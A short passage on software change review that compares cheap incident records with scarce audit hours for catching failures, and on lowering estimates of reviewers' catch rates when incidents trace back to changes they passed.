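Reverts and incident records take much less effort to collect because engineers create them during other work. They are useful for noticing sudden failures, such as a batch of changes that breaks the payment page, but poor for finding stolen logins or slowly corrupted data. A low incident rate in those areas may only mean that nobody has looked. A company with few audit hours should therefore use many of them on code where a failure could go unnoticed.

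The company can also use the methods to check each other. When an incident occurs, it can look up whether a deferred reviewer or an auditor had already passed the change that caused it. If they passed several such changes, the company should lower its estimate of their catch rate and raise the bounds it calculated from clean audits.
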